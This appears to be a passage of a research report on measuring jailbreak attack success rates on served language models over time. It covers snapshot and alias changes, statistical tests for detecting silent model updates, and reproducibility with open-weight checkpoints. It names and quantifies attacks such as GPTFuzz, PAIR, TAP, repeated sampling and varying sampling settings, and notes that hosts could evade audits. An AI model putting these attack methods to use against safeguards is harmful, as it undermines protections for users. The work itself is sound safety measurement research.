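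Whatever the mechanism, this was a safety patch but not a silent update. OpenAI gave the changed model a new dated name, and users could still get the old behaviour by calling the June snapshot, though OpenAI did not say what it had done about jailbreaks.

### The alias switch of 16 February 2024

Researchers have to test a model name repeatedly to find changes in the model behind it. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested the aliases gpt-3.5-turbo and gpt-4 every two weeks for *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*, later renamed *JailbreakRadar*. They used 160 forbidden questions, ten in each of 16 categories, and attacks that need only ordinary access to the model. They generated one reply per attacked question, and GPT-4 judged whether the attack had succeeded. Its judgments agreed with human labels about 95% of the time on a sample of 640 replies.

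Attack success rates on GPT-3.5 showed a clear break at 16 February 2024. The rates for all the attacks except PAIR tended to fall. The hand-written jailbreaks and most of the attacks that disguise the request largely stopped working, while GPTFuzz, PAIR and TAP stayed relatively stable. GPT-4 showed no such break, with only minor declines in the success rates of two attacks.

Liu and colleagues also found a sudden change at the same time in tests that involved no jailbreaks. They had too little time to run every attack weekly, so from the fourth week of 2024 they tracked five classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive or whether two questions mean the same thing. Between 12 and 19 February 2024 (the paper says 2023, evidently by mistake), GPT-3.5's accuracy fell on three tasks and rose on the question-matching task. On the fifth, ordinary accuracy held steady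 but accuracy on deliberately altered inputs improved. The changes were smaller when the prompt included worked examples. GPT-4 again barely changed.

Many well-known jailbreaks stopped working because OpenAI switched gpt-3.5-turbo from the June 2023 snapshot to the January 2024 one. OpenAI had announced in *New embedding models and API updates* that the switch would happen two weeks after the new snapshot's launch. It promised lower prices, better accuracy at answering in a requested format, and a fix for a text-encoding bug, but did not list jailbreak resistance among the improvements. Customers who read the notice would have known that the model was about to change, but not how the change would affect jailbreaks.

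GPT-4 acts as a control because OpenAI pointed gpt-4 to the same June 2023 snapshot throughout, and the attacks, questions and judge were the same for both aliases. If the judge had become stricter in February, GPT-4's scores should have fallen too. Running the attacks on the old GPT-3.5 snapshot under its dated name would have been a better control. A user in the forum thread *Will gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 be unusable soon after 0125 launch?* pointed out that the snapshot would remain available under that name, and OpenAI kept it until September 2024.

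These results are good evidence that repeated testing works. If OpenAI had made the switch without telling anyone, either series would have revealed it and dated it to within a week or two. The classification tests were cheap and harmless, but they would have missed a filter that reacts only to jailbreak text, because such a filter would let every film review through. Tests for safety patches therefore have to include some jailbreaks.

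### Different histories for the alias and the snapshots

OpenAI moved the gpt-3.5-turbo alias directly from the June 2023 snapshot to the January 2024 one, so the alias's users never received the November 2023 snapshot, on which the widely shared jailbreaks had mostly stopped working. Some customers may have preferred this, since one user in the forum thread complained of numerous bugs in the November models.

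The table shows how this affects a comparison, using the GPTFuzz success rates that Liu and colleagues measured on the dated snapshots. It assumes each snapshot behaved the same under the alias as under its own name.

| Date | Snapshot behind gpt-3.5-turbo | ASR, GPTFuzz | Newest GPT-3.5 snapshot | ASR, GPTFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | June 2023 | 85.6% | June 2023 | 85.6% |
| December 2023 | June 2023 | 85.6% | November 2023 | 43.8% |
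| March 2024 | January 2024 | 75.0% | January 2024 | 75.0% |

Two researchers could have reported different histories of GPT-3.5. One who followed the newest snapshot would have seen a large improvement and then a large setback, while one who followed the alias would have seen no change until February and then a modest improvement.

The two series also give different dates for the same kind of patch. Familiar hand-written jailbreaks stopped working in November 2023 among the dated snapshots, but not until February 2024 for users of the alias. Using the alias to measure how quickly OpenAI responds to a published jailbreak would therefore add about three months to the estimate.

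Results that name only the alias can also be hard to reproduce. In their main experiment, Chu and colleagues list the model as gpt-3.5-turbo and report that the AIM jailbreak worked on 99% of questions. That is close to the 96% that Chen and colleagues measured on the June snapshot, which suggests that Chu and colleagues ran their test before the switch. Anyone who tried to reproduce it under the same name in March 2024 would probably have failed, and might have blamed the original study.

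### Small fluctuations after the switch

After 16 February, the attack success rates on GPT-3.5 kept changing slightly from one round to the next. Chu and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have kept updating the model without saying so, and Liu and colleagues offer the same hypothesis for their classification results. If they are right, even a dated snapshot keeps changing. But chance alone can produce small fluctuations in a test of this size.

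With n independent trials and a true success rate p, the standard error of a measured ASR is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

With 160 trials and a true rate of 50%, the standard error is 4.0 points. Two rounds can then differ by about 11 points by chance, the same margin as in the snapshot comparison. At a true rate of 20%, they can differ by about 9 points. Differences smaller than these are poor evidence of an update.

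Chu and colleagues' results also show how noisy such scores can be. In their main experiment, the success rates on GPT-4 have margins of 2 to 11 points, which appear to describe the variation between repeated runs. They later saw minor declines on GPT-4 for two attacks that had succeeded about half the time, and sampling error is largest at success rates near 50%.

There is a complication, because they reused the same 160 questions in every round. The formula above treats each round as a fresh sample, which can overstate the noise. Let pᵢ be the chance that an attack succeeds on question i, and V the variance of these chances across the questions. For a fixed set of questions, the variance of the measured ASR is then

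(p(1 − p) − V) / n

If an attack always works on half of the questions and never on the others, V and p(1 − p) are both 0.25, so the noise disappears and even a two-point movement would mean something had changed. If the attack has the same 50% chance on every question, V is zero and the full error applies.

The real figure lies between these extremes. Chu and colleagues aimed for the most likely reply, which reduces randomness, but automated attacks such as PAIR and TAP can write different prompts each time they run. Running the whole test twice on the same day is a simple way to estimate the variation between runs. If the two results differ by five points, that variation is enough to explain a five-point difference between February and March.

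GPT-4 also judged the replies, so a slight change to it could have moved GPT-3.5's scores. Saving the replies and rescoring them all on one day would remove this possibility.

Tracking many attacks makes false alarms more likely. A team that follows 12 attacks over ten intervals makes 120 comparisons. With the usual 5% significance threshold, about six will look like real changes even if the developer has changed nothing.

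So the fluctuations don't show that OpenAI was updating the January snapshot. They don't show that it wasn't, either, since a test with 160 trials would miss most small changes. Suppose a developer's patch lowers an attack's true success rate from 20% to 15%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the 5% level, each round needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.85) / (0.20 − 0.15)² ≈ 900 trials

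Here 1.96 is the z-value for a two-sided 5% test and 0.84 is the z-value for 80% power. With 160 trials, the chance of detecting the fall is about 22%. The table gives the same calculation for other changes, treating all trials as independent.

| True change in ASR | Trials needed per round for 80% power | Chance of detection with 160 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 45% | About 1,560 | 15% |
| 50% to 40% | About 380 | 44% |
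| 20% to 15% | About 900 | 22% |
| 20% to 10% | About 200 | 72% |
| 10% to 5% | About 430 | 40% |

A study of this size can thus detect a collapse like the one after the alias switch, but it will usually miss a change of five points. A patch that stops one variant of a jailbreak, or a slightly stricter filter, could easily have an effect that small.

Running 900 trials per round is easy with fixed prompts but slow with automated attacks. Chu and colleagues report that PAIR took an average of 701 minutes to attack their 160 questions, and TAP took 772. At the same speed, 900 questions would take PAIR about 66 hours and TAP about 72. Chu and colleagues warn that their times are rough because they depend on outside services. Even so, a team could hardly run a dozen such attacks every week.

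Researchers can reach 900 trials without needing 900 different questions by sending the same 160 questions about six times each. This works well for deciding whether a system has changed, because researchers can compare replies to the same questions over time. It is less useful for estimating how often the attack works in general, since researchers learn little about other questions from six replies to one.

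### Changes that developers confirmed

Developers could settle the questions these tests leave open. Shen and colleagues reported their findings to OpenAI, to three other organisations whose models they had tested, and to FlowGPT, a prompt-sharing website. By the time they submitted the paper, only LMSYS, which makes the open-weight model Vicuna, had acknowledged the report. They were therefore still inferring OpenAI's defence against the jailbreaks from its model's behaviour.

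The behaviour of jailbreak users is another indirect sign of patching. Shen and colleagues saw no new prompts from the original "Do Anything Now" family after October 2023, and suggest that OpenAI's continued patching may be the reason. They also found that jailbreaks were longest in June, September and November 2023, months in which OpenAI released updates. Users may have written longer prompts because short ones had stopped working, but they may also have moved on to new ideas, so this is much weaker evidence than a direct test.

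OpenAI's 2025 account of the GPT-4o update and Anthropic's April 2026 account of Claude Code are useful examples of a developer confirming changes, though neither concerned a reported jailbreak. Both gave the dates of the changes and the parts of the served system involved, so someone with daily test results could match a change in scores to its cause.

The most useful record of a safety patch would give the date, the part of the system that changed and the names of the affected models. A developer could publish all of this without describing the jailbreak or how the new defence detects it. With those details for November 2023, a reader could tell whether the drop to 10.3% came from the weights of one snapshot or from a filter that OpenAI might later have removed, loosened or extended to its other models.

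## Statistical tests for whether a served model has changed

Repeating jailbreaks every two weeks revealed the alias switch of February 2024, but a test with 160 trials per round misses most small changes. Researchers can look for these by comparing the text of the replies, usually to harmless prompts, instead of counting successful attacks.

The methods below test whether two sets of replies come from the same distribution, meaning that any given reply was equally likely in each. The sets might be collected from one model a month apart, or from two hosts of the same model. A statistical test assumes that the distributions are the same and computes a p-value, the probability under that assumption of a difference at least as large as the observed one. If the p-value falls below a threshold, often 5%, the tester concludes that something has changed. That threshold is also the false-positive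 rate, the share of unchanged systems that the test flags. The power of a test is its chance of flagging a system that has changed.

### Model Equality Testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare whole replies. They measure the similarity k of two replies to the same prompt by counting the positions at which both have the same token. Replies to different prompts get a similarity of zero. With N replies in each set, the distance between the sets is

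MMD = (sum of k within the old set + sum of k within the new set) / (N(N − 1)) − 2 × (sum of k between the sets) / N²

Each pair within a set counts once in each order, and no reply is paired with itself. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is near zero when replies resemble the other set as much as their own, and it grows as the sets become less similar.

Suppose a prompt asks for a colour and a fruit. All four old replies are "red apple" and all four new ones are "blue apple". Replies from the same set match at two positions and replies from different sets match at one, so the distance is 2 + 2 − 2 × 1 = 2. The tester checks whether 2 is large with a permutation test, which splits the eight replies into two groups of four in every possible way and recomputes the distance each time. Of the 70 possible splits, two give a distance of 2 (the original split and the same split with the groups swapped),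 32 give 0.25 and 36 give −0.33. The p-value is 2/70, or 0.029, so the tester concludes that the model has changed. If one of the new replies had been "red apple", 10 of the 70 splits would have matched the observed distance. The p-value would have been 0.14, and the tester would have needed more replies to conclude that the model had changed.

This distance can miss a change because it depends only on how often each token appears at each position. Suppose a model answers "red apple" half the time and "blue pear" the other half, and an update makes it answer "red pear" and "blue apple" equally often. The expected distance is zero even though every reply is new.

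Gao and colleagues tested the method on open-weight models that they had altered. They used 25 prompts from Wikipedia, with an average of ten replies per prompt and up to 50 tokens per reply. Some of the altered models were quantised, meaning their weights were stored with fewer bits to save memory. Others had a statistical watermark in their text. The median power was 77.4%, but power varied widely. The test always detected 4-bit quantisation of Llama-3 70B, but it detected 8-bit quantisation of Llama-3.1 8B only 8% of the time, barely more than its false-positive rate.

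Fine-tuning a model on code also changed how it continued Wikipedia paragraphs. After 42 training steps, the test detected this change more than half the time. Safety training may similarly cause detectable changes in replies unrelated to safety.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints (a model as served by one company) at nine companies that hosted Meta's Llama models. They flagged 11 of them as different from the weights Meta had published. Each check cost less than a dollar. They flagged an endpoint only if it differed from the published weights at both full and half precision, so ordinary rounding should not explain the result. Passing was weaker evidence. Together AI had disclosed that it quantised its models, but all its endpoints passed. (Liang co-founded Together, as the paper discloses.)

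### The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on features of the text

Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, reduce each text to one number, such as its word count, its emotional tone, or its perplexity (how surprising an older model, GPT-2, finds the text). They then compare the two distributions of that number with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic

D = the largest value of |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|

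where F₁(x) is the share of texts in the first set that score x or less, and F₂(x) is the same share in the second. If 30% of the old replies and 70% of the new ones have at most 50 words, D is at least 0.4. Word count could be a useful feature for jailbreak research, since refusals are often short.

Dima and colleagues had five OpenAI models write fictional reviews, news stories and tweets, 22,000 texts per model. Applied to perplexity, the test correctly found no difference between two halves of the same model's output. It separated all four pairs of different models they compared, with D between 0.18 and 0.52. Some other features, such as the frequency of common verbs, did not separate every pair.

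They also mixed texts from text-davinci-003 and its successor, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, to imitate an update that arrives while the tester is still collecting replies. The test detected differences of four or five percentage points in the mix, but not of one point. Simple arithmetic explains this. D was 0.365 between the two pure sets, so changing a share s of the texts should produce a D of about 0.365 × s. For four points that is 0.015, which is what they measured. With n texts in each set, D has to exceed roughly

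1.36 × √(2/n)

to be significant at the 5% level, or 0.013 for 22,000 texts. A one-point change gives a D of about 0.004, which would reach the threshold only with some 280,000 texts in each set. This kind of monitoring could not have noticed Anthropic's routing fault of August 2025 while it affected 0.8% of requests.

Even the result for four points may be optimistic. The two one-point comparisons had p-values of 0.995 and 1.000, and fresh samples would rarely agree so closely. The sets probably had most of their texts in common, which removes much of the noise a tester would face when collecting new texts each time.

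### The rank-based uniformity test

A tester with a trusted copy of the model needs far fewer paid requests. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) send each of 100 ordinary user prompts to the API once and generate 100 replies to each prompt on their own copy.

They give every reply a score that measures how far down the copy's list of likely next tokens its tokens tend to be. They then find where the API's reply falls among the copy's replies:

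r = (number of copy's replies with a lower score + U × number with the same score) / 100

U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the API serves the same model, r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If it serves a different one, the values of r tend to bunch together. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures the bunching. With n prompts and the values of r sorted from smallest to largest, it is

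ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎)²

Four evenly spread values (0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875) give a test statistic of 0.02, the minimum for n = 4. The values 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95 give 0.78, well above the 5% threshold of about 0.46.

In one experiment, Zhu and colleagues added a hidden jailbreak instruction to two open-weight models, using three prompts adapted from the collection of Shen and colleagues. They varied the share of requests sent to the altered model from zero to 100%. Averaged over that range, the power of their test was between 0.86 and 0.90, compared with 0.75 to 0.82 for MMD. So a hidden instruction that weakens a model's refusals can noticeably change its answers to everyday questions. Both tests detected 8-bit versions of two models at rates only slightly above their false-positive rate.

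The test can't check GPT or Claude models, because outsiders have no copy of their weights to run.

### Log-probability tracking

Some APIs return the log probabilities of the most likely tokens, which reveal much more than the chosen token does. Suppose an update raises a token's probability from 50% to 52%. A tester who sees only the chosen tokens needs about 9,800 replies from each version for an 80% chance of detecting the change. With log probabilities, the tester can read it almost directly, as a shift from −0.69 to −0.65.

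Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x", ask for one token, and repeat this ten times. They average the log probability of each token over the ten replies and compare the averages with those from an earlier set:

S = (1/n) × Σ |old average − new average|

The sum runs over all n tokens that appear in either set. APIs return at most the top 5 to 20 tokens, so the method assigns any token missing from a reply the lowest value in that reply. A permutation test then gives the p-value.

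The TinyChange benchmark measures the sensitivity of each method using 58 altered versions of a model, made by fine-tuning it for 1 to 512 steps, removing some of its weights, or adding random noise to them. Each method's score is its AUC, the probability that a changed model produces a larger test statistic than an unchanged one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Over five models, log-probability tracking scored 0.915, a set of 100 multiple-choice algebra questions scored 0.878, and Model Equality Testing scored 0.670. At GPT-4.1's prices, a year of hourly checks would cost $0.14 with log-probability tracking, $332 with the algebra questions, and $146 with Model Equality Testing.

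Tracking could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. It did much worse with LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights. On one small model, a LoRA step changed the weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary step. Even this test might therefore miss a jailbreak patch made with a brief round of LoRA training.

The bigger problem is access to log probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues got them from only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' models.

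### B3IT and nearly tied tokens

Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT) achieves similar sensitivity using only the tokens a model returns. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for prompts on which two possible first tokens are almost tied.

Models give each token a raw score, and the temperature T determines how strongly the highest score wins. With two candidate tokens whose scores differ by g, the probability of the leading one is

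p = 1 / (1 + e^(−g/T))

If the scores are tied, g is zero and each token appears half the time at any temperature above zero. The table shows how often a token appears after an update raises its score by 0.01, both on a prompt where the scores were tied and on one where the token was already ahead by 2.

| Temperature | Tied before, ahead by 0.01 after | Ahead by 2 before, 2.01 after |
|---|---|---|
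| 1 | 50% to 50.2% | 88.1% to 88.2% |
| 0.01 | 50% to 73% | 100% before and after |
| 0.001 | 50% to over 99.99% | 100% before and after |

At a very low temperature, the tied prompt goes from giving two equally likely answers to always giving the same one, while the other prompt's answer doesn't change. The paper proves a general version of this result. For two tokens, the squared signal-to-noise ratio of one reply is p(1 − p)δ²/T², where p is the probability of one of the tokens, δ is the change in the gap between their scores, and T is the temperature. A tie keeps p(1 − p) at 1/4, so the ratio grows without limit as T falls. Without a tie, p(1 − p) shrinks much faster than T², so the ratio falls to zero.

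Exact ties are common in practice, although in theory they should almost never happen. The paper attributes this to rounding and to small variations between runs. To find ties, the tester sends many very short inputs three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce more than one answer. The tester then records 50 replies to each of five such inputs. Each later check needs only three replies per input.

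Three replies to one input would be too few to show that the model has changed. If two tokens are equally likely, all three replies agree a quarter of the time even when nothing has changed. The chance of this happening on all five inputs is (1/4)⁵, or about one in a thousand.

B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 on an extended version of TinyChange, at a cost of $2.20 for a year of hourly checks. The best version of Model Equality Testing reached 0.88 for $67. The claim that B3IT costs a thirtieth as much as other black-box methods comes from this comparison, which covers only small changes to models with at most nine billion parameters.

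Chauvin and colleagues found at least one nearly tied input on 78% of 131 endpoints. They excluded endpoints that cost more than $0.50 per million tokens on average, so the result is weak evidence about the most expensive models. The method could not work on two endpoints because the host hid the model's reasoning, including the first token.

The cheapest methods need custom temperatures or token probabilities, and developers are withdrawing access to both. GPT-6 Astra offers neither, so the last column of this table applies to it.

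| Method | Requests per check in the main experiments | What the tester needs | Usable on GPT-6 Astra? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | 250 | Text of replies | In principle |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on text features | Up to 22,000 | Text of replies | In principle |
| Rank-based uniformity test | 100, plus 10,000 on a local copy | The model's weights | No |
| Log-probability tracking | 10 | Log probabilities | No |
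| B3IT | 15 | Temperature at or near zero, visible first token | No |

### Randomness from hardware and batching

Sending "x" to an unchanged model twice can give two slightly different sets of log probabilities. Servers process many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which affects the result because computers round. If a machine keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 and then adding another 4 gives 1,000, while adding the two 4s first and then 1,000 gives 1,010. Successive requests can also run on different types of chip.

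A test has to allow for variation caused by server load. In their log-probability study, Chauvin and colleagues mixed their prompts with random user requests when they measured how much an unchanged model varies. A tester of a live service can do something similar by collecting the baseline at different hours and on different days. The permutation test assumes that old and new replies are interchangeable if the model is the same. That assumption may fail if the tester collects one set on a quiet night and the other at a busy time, and a change in load may then look like a change in the model.

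Zhu and colleagues ran the same three models on two types of graphics chip. At a nominal false-positive rate of 5%, MMD indicated a difference in 8% to 14% of tests, and the rank-based test did so in 6% to 9%. The excess may come from the hardware or from imperfections in the tests. Either way, someone who relied on the nominal rate would conclude too often that an unchanged model had changed.

Frequent checks raise the number of false alarms. An hourly test at the 5% significance level would produce about 438 a year on a model that never changed.

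### What monitoring of live services found

When Chauvin and colleagues tracked 189 endpoints every hour for over four months in 2025, they avoided that flood by reporting a change only when S rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also exceeded 1.0. An S of 1.0 means that token probabilities typically changed by a factor of about 2.7, so this stricter rule made their monitoring much less sensitive than their laboratory test.

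Testing found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints at seven companies. Some affected models with dated names, such as Fireworks AI's deepseek-chat-v3-0324, which had three suspected changes between June and December. All but three of the 37 were on open-weight models.

No company confirmed any of these changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply when asked about earlier suspected changes. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, although Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

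The 19 OpenAI endpoints showed no changes in a combined 6.9 years of observation. If changes occur at random, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.43 per endpoint per year, half the average of 0.86 for all companies. This result is some evidence that OpenAI's API models were fairly stable in 2025. But it doesn't show whether OpenAI was updating GPT-3.5 in early 2024, as Chu and colleagues suspected, or whether it changed a filter that ignores the letter "x".

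Chauvin and colleagues used B3IT to check 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together's public changelog confirmed one of them. On 29 January 2026, the company had redirected Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a newer model with twice as many parameters. A jailbreak study that used the old name through Together in February would have tested the wrong model. Two more changes affected DeepSeek-V3-0324 at other hosts and may have been similar replacements.

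They counted a change only if the replies stayed close to the baseline for at least four days and then differed from it for at least four. This rule excludes most chance fluctuations, but it also excludes short-lived updates. OpenAI began reversing its sycophantic GPT-4o update three days after the rollout finished, so the rule could have missed a change of that length.

### From a detected change to a change in safety

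A significant result shows only that the replies differ. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned two models on ordinary instructions and, separately, on harmful question-answering data. Their test detected both kinds of training within the first pass through the data, but the p-value alone could not have shown which models had become less safe.

Some alarms are unrelated to the model's behaviour. One host's API removed the space at the start of each reply, and MMD then detected a difference in every test. When Zhu and colleagues restored the space, MMD detected a difference in 21% of tests. In the log-probability study, one suspected change replaced the tokens but left their probabilities the same, probably because the host had altered how it converts tokens to text.

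The size of a distance is only a rough guide to its importance. Gao and colleagues compared Llama hosts on programming problems and found that the MMD explained about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences (R² = 0.392). They did not make the same comparison for attack success rates, where the relationship could be weaker or stronger. When a test flags a change, it is therefore sensible to rerun a saved set of jailbreaks and harmless questions and check whether the answer rates have moved.

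### Patches that ordinary prompts miss

Any test that uses ordinary prompts would miss a filter that blocks only jailbreak-like text, as would the classification tests of Liu and colleagues. The test's power to detect such a filter equals its false-positive rate, regardless of the number of samples.

A patch made through training, by contrast, changes the weights, which the model uses for every prompt, so a sensitive test has a good chance of detecting it in ordinary replies. The experiment in which training on code altered Wikipedia text supports this, as does the test that used the letter "x" to detect a single step of fine-tuning.

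Researchers could narrow down where a patch is by running ordinary prompts and known jailbreaks side by side. If the jailbreaks stop working and a sensitive test detects no change in ordinary replies, a filter is the more likely explanation, although a very small update to the weights remains possible. If both change on the same day, the developer has probably altered the weights or the hidden instructions, and may also have added a filter that this comparison would not reveal. Asking harmless questions inside the jailbreaks, as Shen and colleagues did with a simple sum, would help show what triggers the refusals.

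### Probes that are close to refusal

Adding jailbreaks and borderline requests to the monitoring set would cover part of this gap. The best probes are prompts that a model refuses about half the time, for the same reason that tied tokens are useful. A small shift towards refusal that lowers the answer rate from 50% to 40% on such a prompt would lower it only from 1% to 0.7% on a prompt that the model almost always refuses. Sending about 40 borderline prompts ten times each would give roughly an 80% chance of detecting the drop from 50% to 40%.

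The tester should choose the probes from one set of replies and then record a fresh baseline. A prompt that was refused in two out of four trials may have a true refusal rate of 80%. If those four replies also serve as the baseline, a later measurement of 80% will look like a patch. B3IT avoids this by searching for probes with three replies per input and then collecting 50 new ones for the baseline.

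Such probes would show whether refusals had become more or less common, which none of the general tests can do. They would not measure how well the model resists jailbreaks overall, because the tester picked them for being borderline. They could also miss a patch against a jailbreak outside the set. Each probe also needs a harmless counterpart with similar wording, so that the tester can distinguish a patch from a general increase in caution.

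Sending the same jailbreaks every day also reveals them to the developer, which could block the account or train the model on those prompts. Zhu and colleagues warn that a dishonest host could recognise unusual test prompts and send them to the original model. Their solution is to use prompts that look like normal traffic, but someone who has to send jailbreaks can't do that. Holding back some jailbreaks and using them rarely would reduce the problem but provide fewer measurements.

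### Samples saved in advance

All of these methods compare new replies with reference replies. A tester can generate the reference replies for an open-weight model from the published weights at any time, but for a closed model, someone must have saved them before the change. Replies saved afterwards can only help detect later changes.

Replies saved for another purpose may not be enough to test whether a model has changed. The MMD formula compares replies to the same prompt within each set, so each set needs at least two replies per prompt, and the settings must match those of the later test. The replies that Shen and colleagues collected would meet the first condition, but nobody can collect a second set from the GPT-3.5 snapshots they tested.

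A team that wants to know whether OpenAI changes its remaining GPT-4o snapshots before their January shutdown has to save its first replies now.

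## What archived open-weight checkpoints can and cannot replace

To test an old model against an attack invented after its shutdown, a researcher needs the model itself, not just saved replies. An open-weight checkpoint is a saved set of model parameters that anyone can download and run. Once a researcher has downloaded a copy, the developer can't patch it, point its name to a different model or shut it down.

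### What a saved checkpoint makes possible

Researchers still run new experiments on models from 2023. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) covers seven open-weight models, including the 7- and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have shut down their closed models of that age. One of the three attacks in the study requires access to the model's parameters, which an ordinary API doesn't provide.

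Researchers can also attack a checkpoint any number of times. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports a repeated-sampling attack with about 10,000 tries per prompt on open-weight models of intermediate size. With that many independent tries, an attack that works once in 5,000 has an 86% chance of succeeding at least once, while a test with 50 tries would almost always miss it. The team didn't repeat the work on frontier models because they lacked the computing power and the developers' terms of service forbade it. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026), which compares many variants of the same attack, leaves out closed models because the API calls needed to test every variant would have been expensive.

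Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) set out which claims each kind of model can support in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* A closed model is enough to prove that something is possible, such as that a certain jailbreak worked on a certain day. To compare two models, researchers need to know that each stays the same and that the behaviour comes from the model and not from other software around it. They consider open weights sufficient to meet both requirements, provided the researchers have the computing power to run the models.

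### What to save along with the weights

Identical weights don't guarantee identical results. Liu and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B Chat using the same 160 forbidden questions and judge instructions that Chu and colleagues had used on that model. Without an attack, Liu and colleagues measured an answer rate of 0%, while Chu and colleagues measured 31%. With the GPTFuzz attack, the success rates were 24% and 41%, respectively.

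The baseline gap may come from the "clean" description that Liu and colleagues placed before each question. Anyone who has the description can test this on Llama 2, but not on the retired GPT-3.5 snapshots, by running the questions with and without it.

To make a result repeatable, a team has to save more than the weights.

| Item to save | Why it matters in a jailbreak test |
|---|---|
| Hash of each weight file | Confirms that two teams ran the same parameters |
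| Tokenizer | Splits text into tokens, which matters most for attacks made of odd characters |
| Chat template | Marks where each turn begins, in the format the model saw in training |
| System prompt, even if empty | Can make refusals more or less common |
| Numerical precision | Compressed weights can give different replies |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, maximum length and number of replies all affect the score |
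| Inference software and hardware | Supply default settings and affect rounding |
| Attack program and judge | Determine the prompts and what counts as a success |

A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and changing even one character of the file changes the code. Hashes matter because a repository's name, much like an alias, can refer to different files over time. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, a developer can replace files under the same name, and a program that requests the model by name normally gets the current ones. Michaelov and colleagues warn that an open-weight model can be updated or become unavailable. They advise researchers to record when and where they downloaded it and, if the licence allows, to keep a copy they can share.

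Default settings are easy to overlook. Liu and colleagues ran the Llama and Qwen models at a temperature of 0.6, which they describe as their software's default. Nguyen and colleagues used Ollama, a program for running models locally, with its default of 0.8. They sent each request unchanged 100 times, and half of the requests got at least one successful reply according to their stricter judge. Because defaults differ between programs, a team that reports only "default settings" hasn't given others enough information to repeat the test.

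Varying the sampling settings can itself be an attack. Chu and colleagues tested one method that keeps the question the same and varies the settings over 50 replies. It succeeded on 72% of questions for Llama 2, compared with 31% for a single ordinary reply.

Numerical precision matters most when a team compresses a large model to fit its hardware. Gao and colleagues found that storing weights in 16 bits instead of 32 was much harder to detect in a model's replies than compressing them to 8 or 4 bits. A team that runs the weights on its own hardware avoids commercial hosts, whose versions sometimes differ from the published one.

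Attack code can be unavailable too. Chu and colleagues couldn't get the code for an attack called MasterKey, so they approximated it with a template from the paper that introduced it. If a later team runs that approximation on an old checkpoint and it fails, the original attack may still have worked.

### Llama and Qwen from one version to the next

Liu and colleagues ran the same three automated attacks on Llama and Qwen models as on the GPT snapshots. Researchers can still test new attacks on the Llama and Qwen models, but not on most of the GPT snapshots. The table converts the Llama refusal rates into answer rates. A base model is trained only to continue text, while a chat model is trained further to answer users and refuse some requests.

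| Model | Type | Baseline answer rate | ASR, GPTFuzz | ASR, PAIR | ASR, TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | Base | 3.1% | 37.5% | 75.8% | 56.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | Base | 0.6% | 17.5% | 11.2% | 8.8% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Chat | 0.0% | 23.8% | 56.9% | 44.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | Base | 4.4% | 38.7% | 65.0% | 59.4% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Chat | 3.1% | 31.9% | 41.2% | 31.9% |
| Llama 1 13B | Base | 0.0% | 22.5% | 74.4% | 65.0% |
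| Llama 2 13B | Base | 0.6% | 25.0% | 39.4% | 30.6% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | Chat | 0.0% | 32.5% | 45.6% | 31.9% |
| Llama 1 65B | Base | 0.6% | 25.6% | 78.1% | 68.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | Base | 0.0% | 41.9% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | Chat | 0.0% | 35.0% | 57.5% | 43.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | Base | 3.1% | 59.4% | 81.9% | 71.3% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | Chat | 8.8% | 32.5% | 50.0% | 53.1% |

Versions are most fairly compared using chat models of similar size. From Llama 2 7B Chat to Llama 3 8B Instruct, PAIR's success rate fell by about 16 points and TAP's by about 12. Both changes slightly exceed sampling error for 160 questions, but GPTFuzz's rise of 8 points does not. No change among the 70B chat models exceeds sampling error. The evidence for progress from Llama 2 to Llama 3 is therefore modest and limited to the smaller models.

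Liu and colleagues judge the Llama 3 models more harshly, calling their overall performance much worse in all tasks. For jailbreaks, that verdict depends heavily on the base models. (They also write that the Llama 3 70B base model refused most often under attack, although their own figures show that it refused least often.)

The Qwen models are all chat models, so their versions are easier to compare.

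| Model | Baseline answer rate | ASR, GPTFuzz | ASR, PAIR | ASR, TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 7B | 75.0% | 88.1% | 83.8% | 82.5% |
| Qwen2 7B | 68.8% | 86.3% | 83.1% | 84.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60.0% | 78.7% | 83.1% | 83.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 9.4% | 86.3% | 81.9% | 81.2% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 36.9% | 77.5% | 82.5% | 81.2% |
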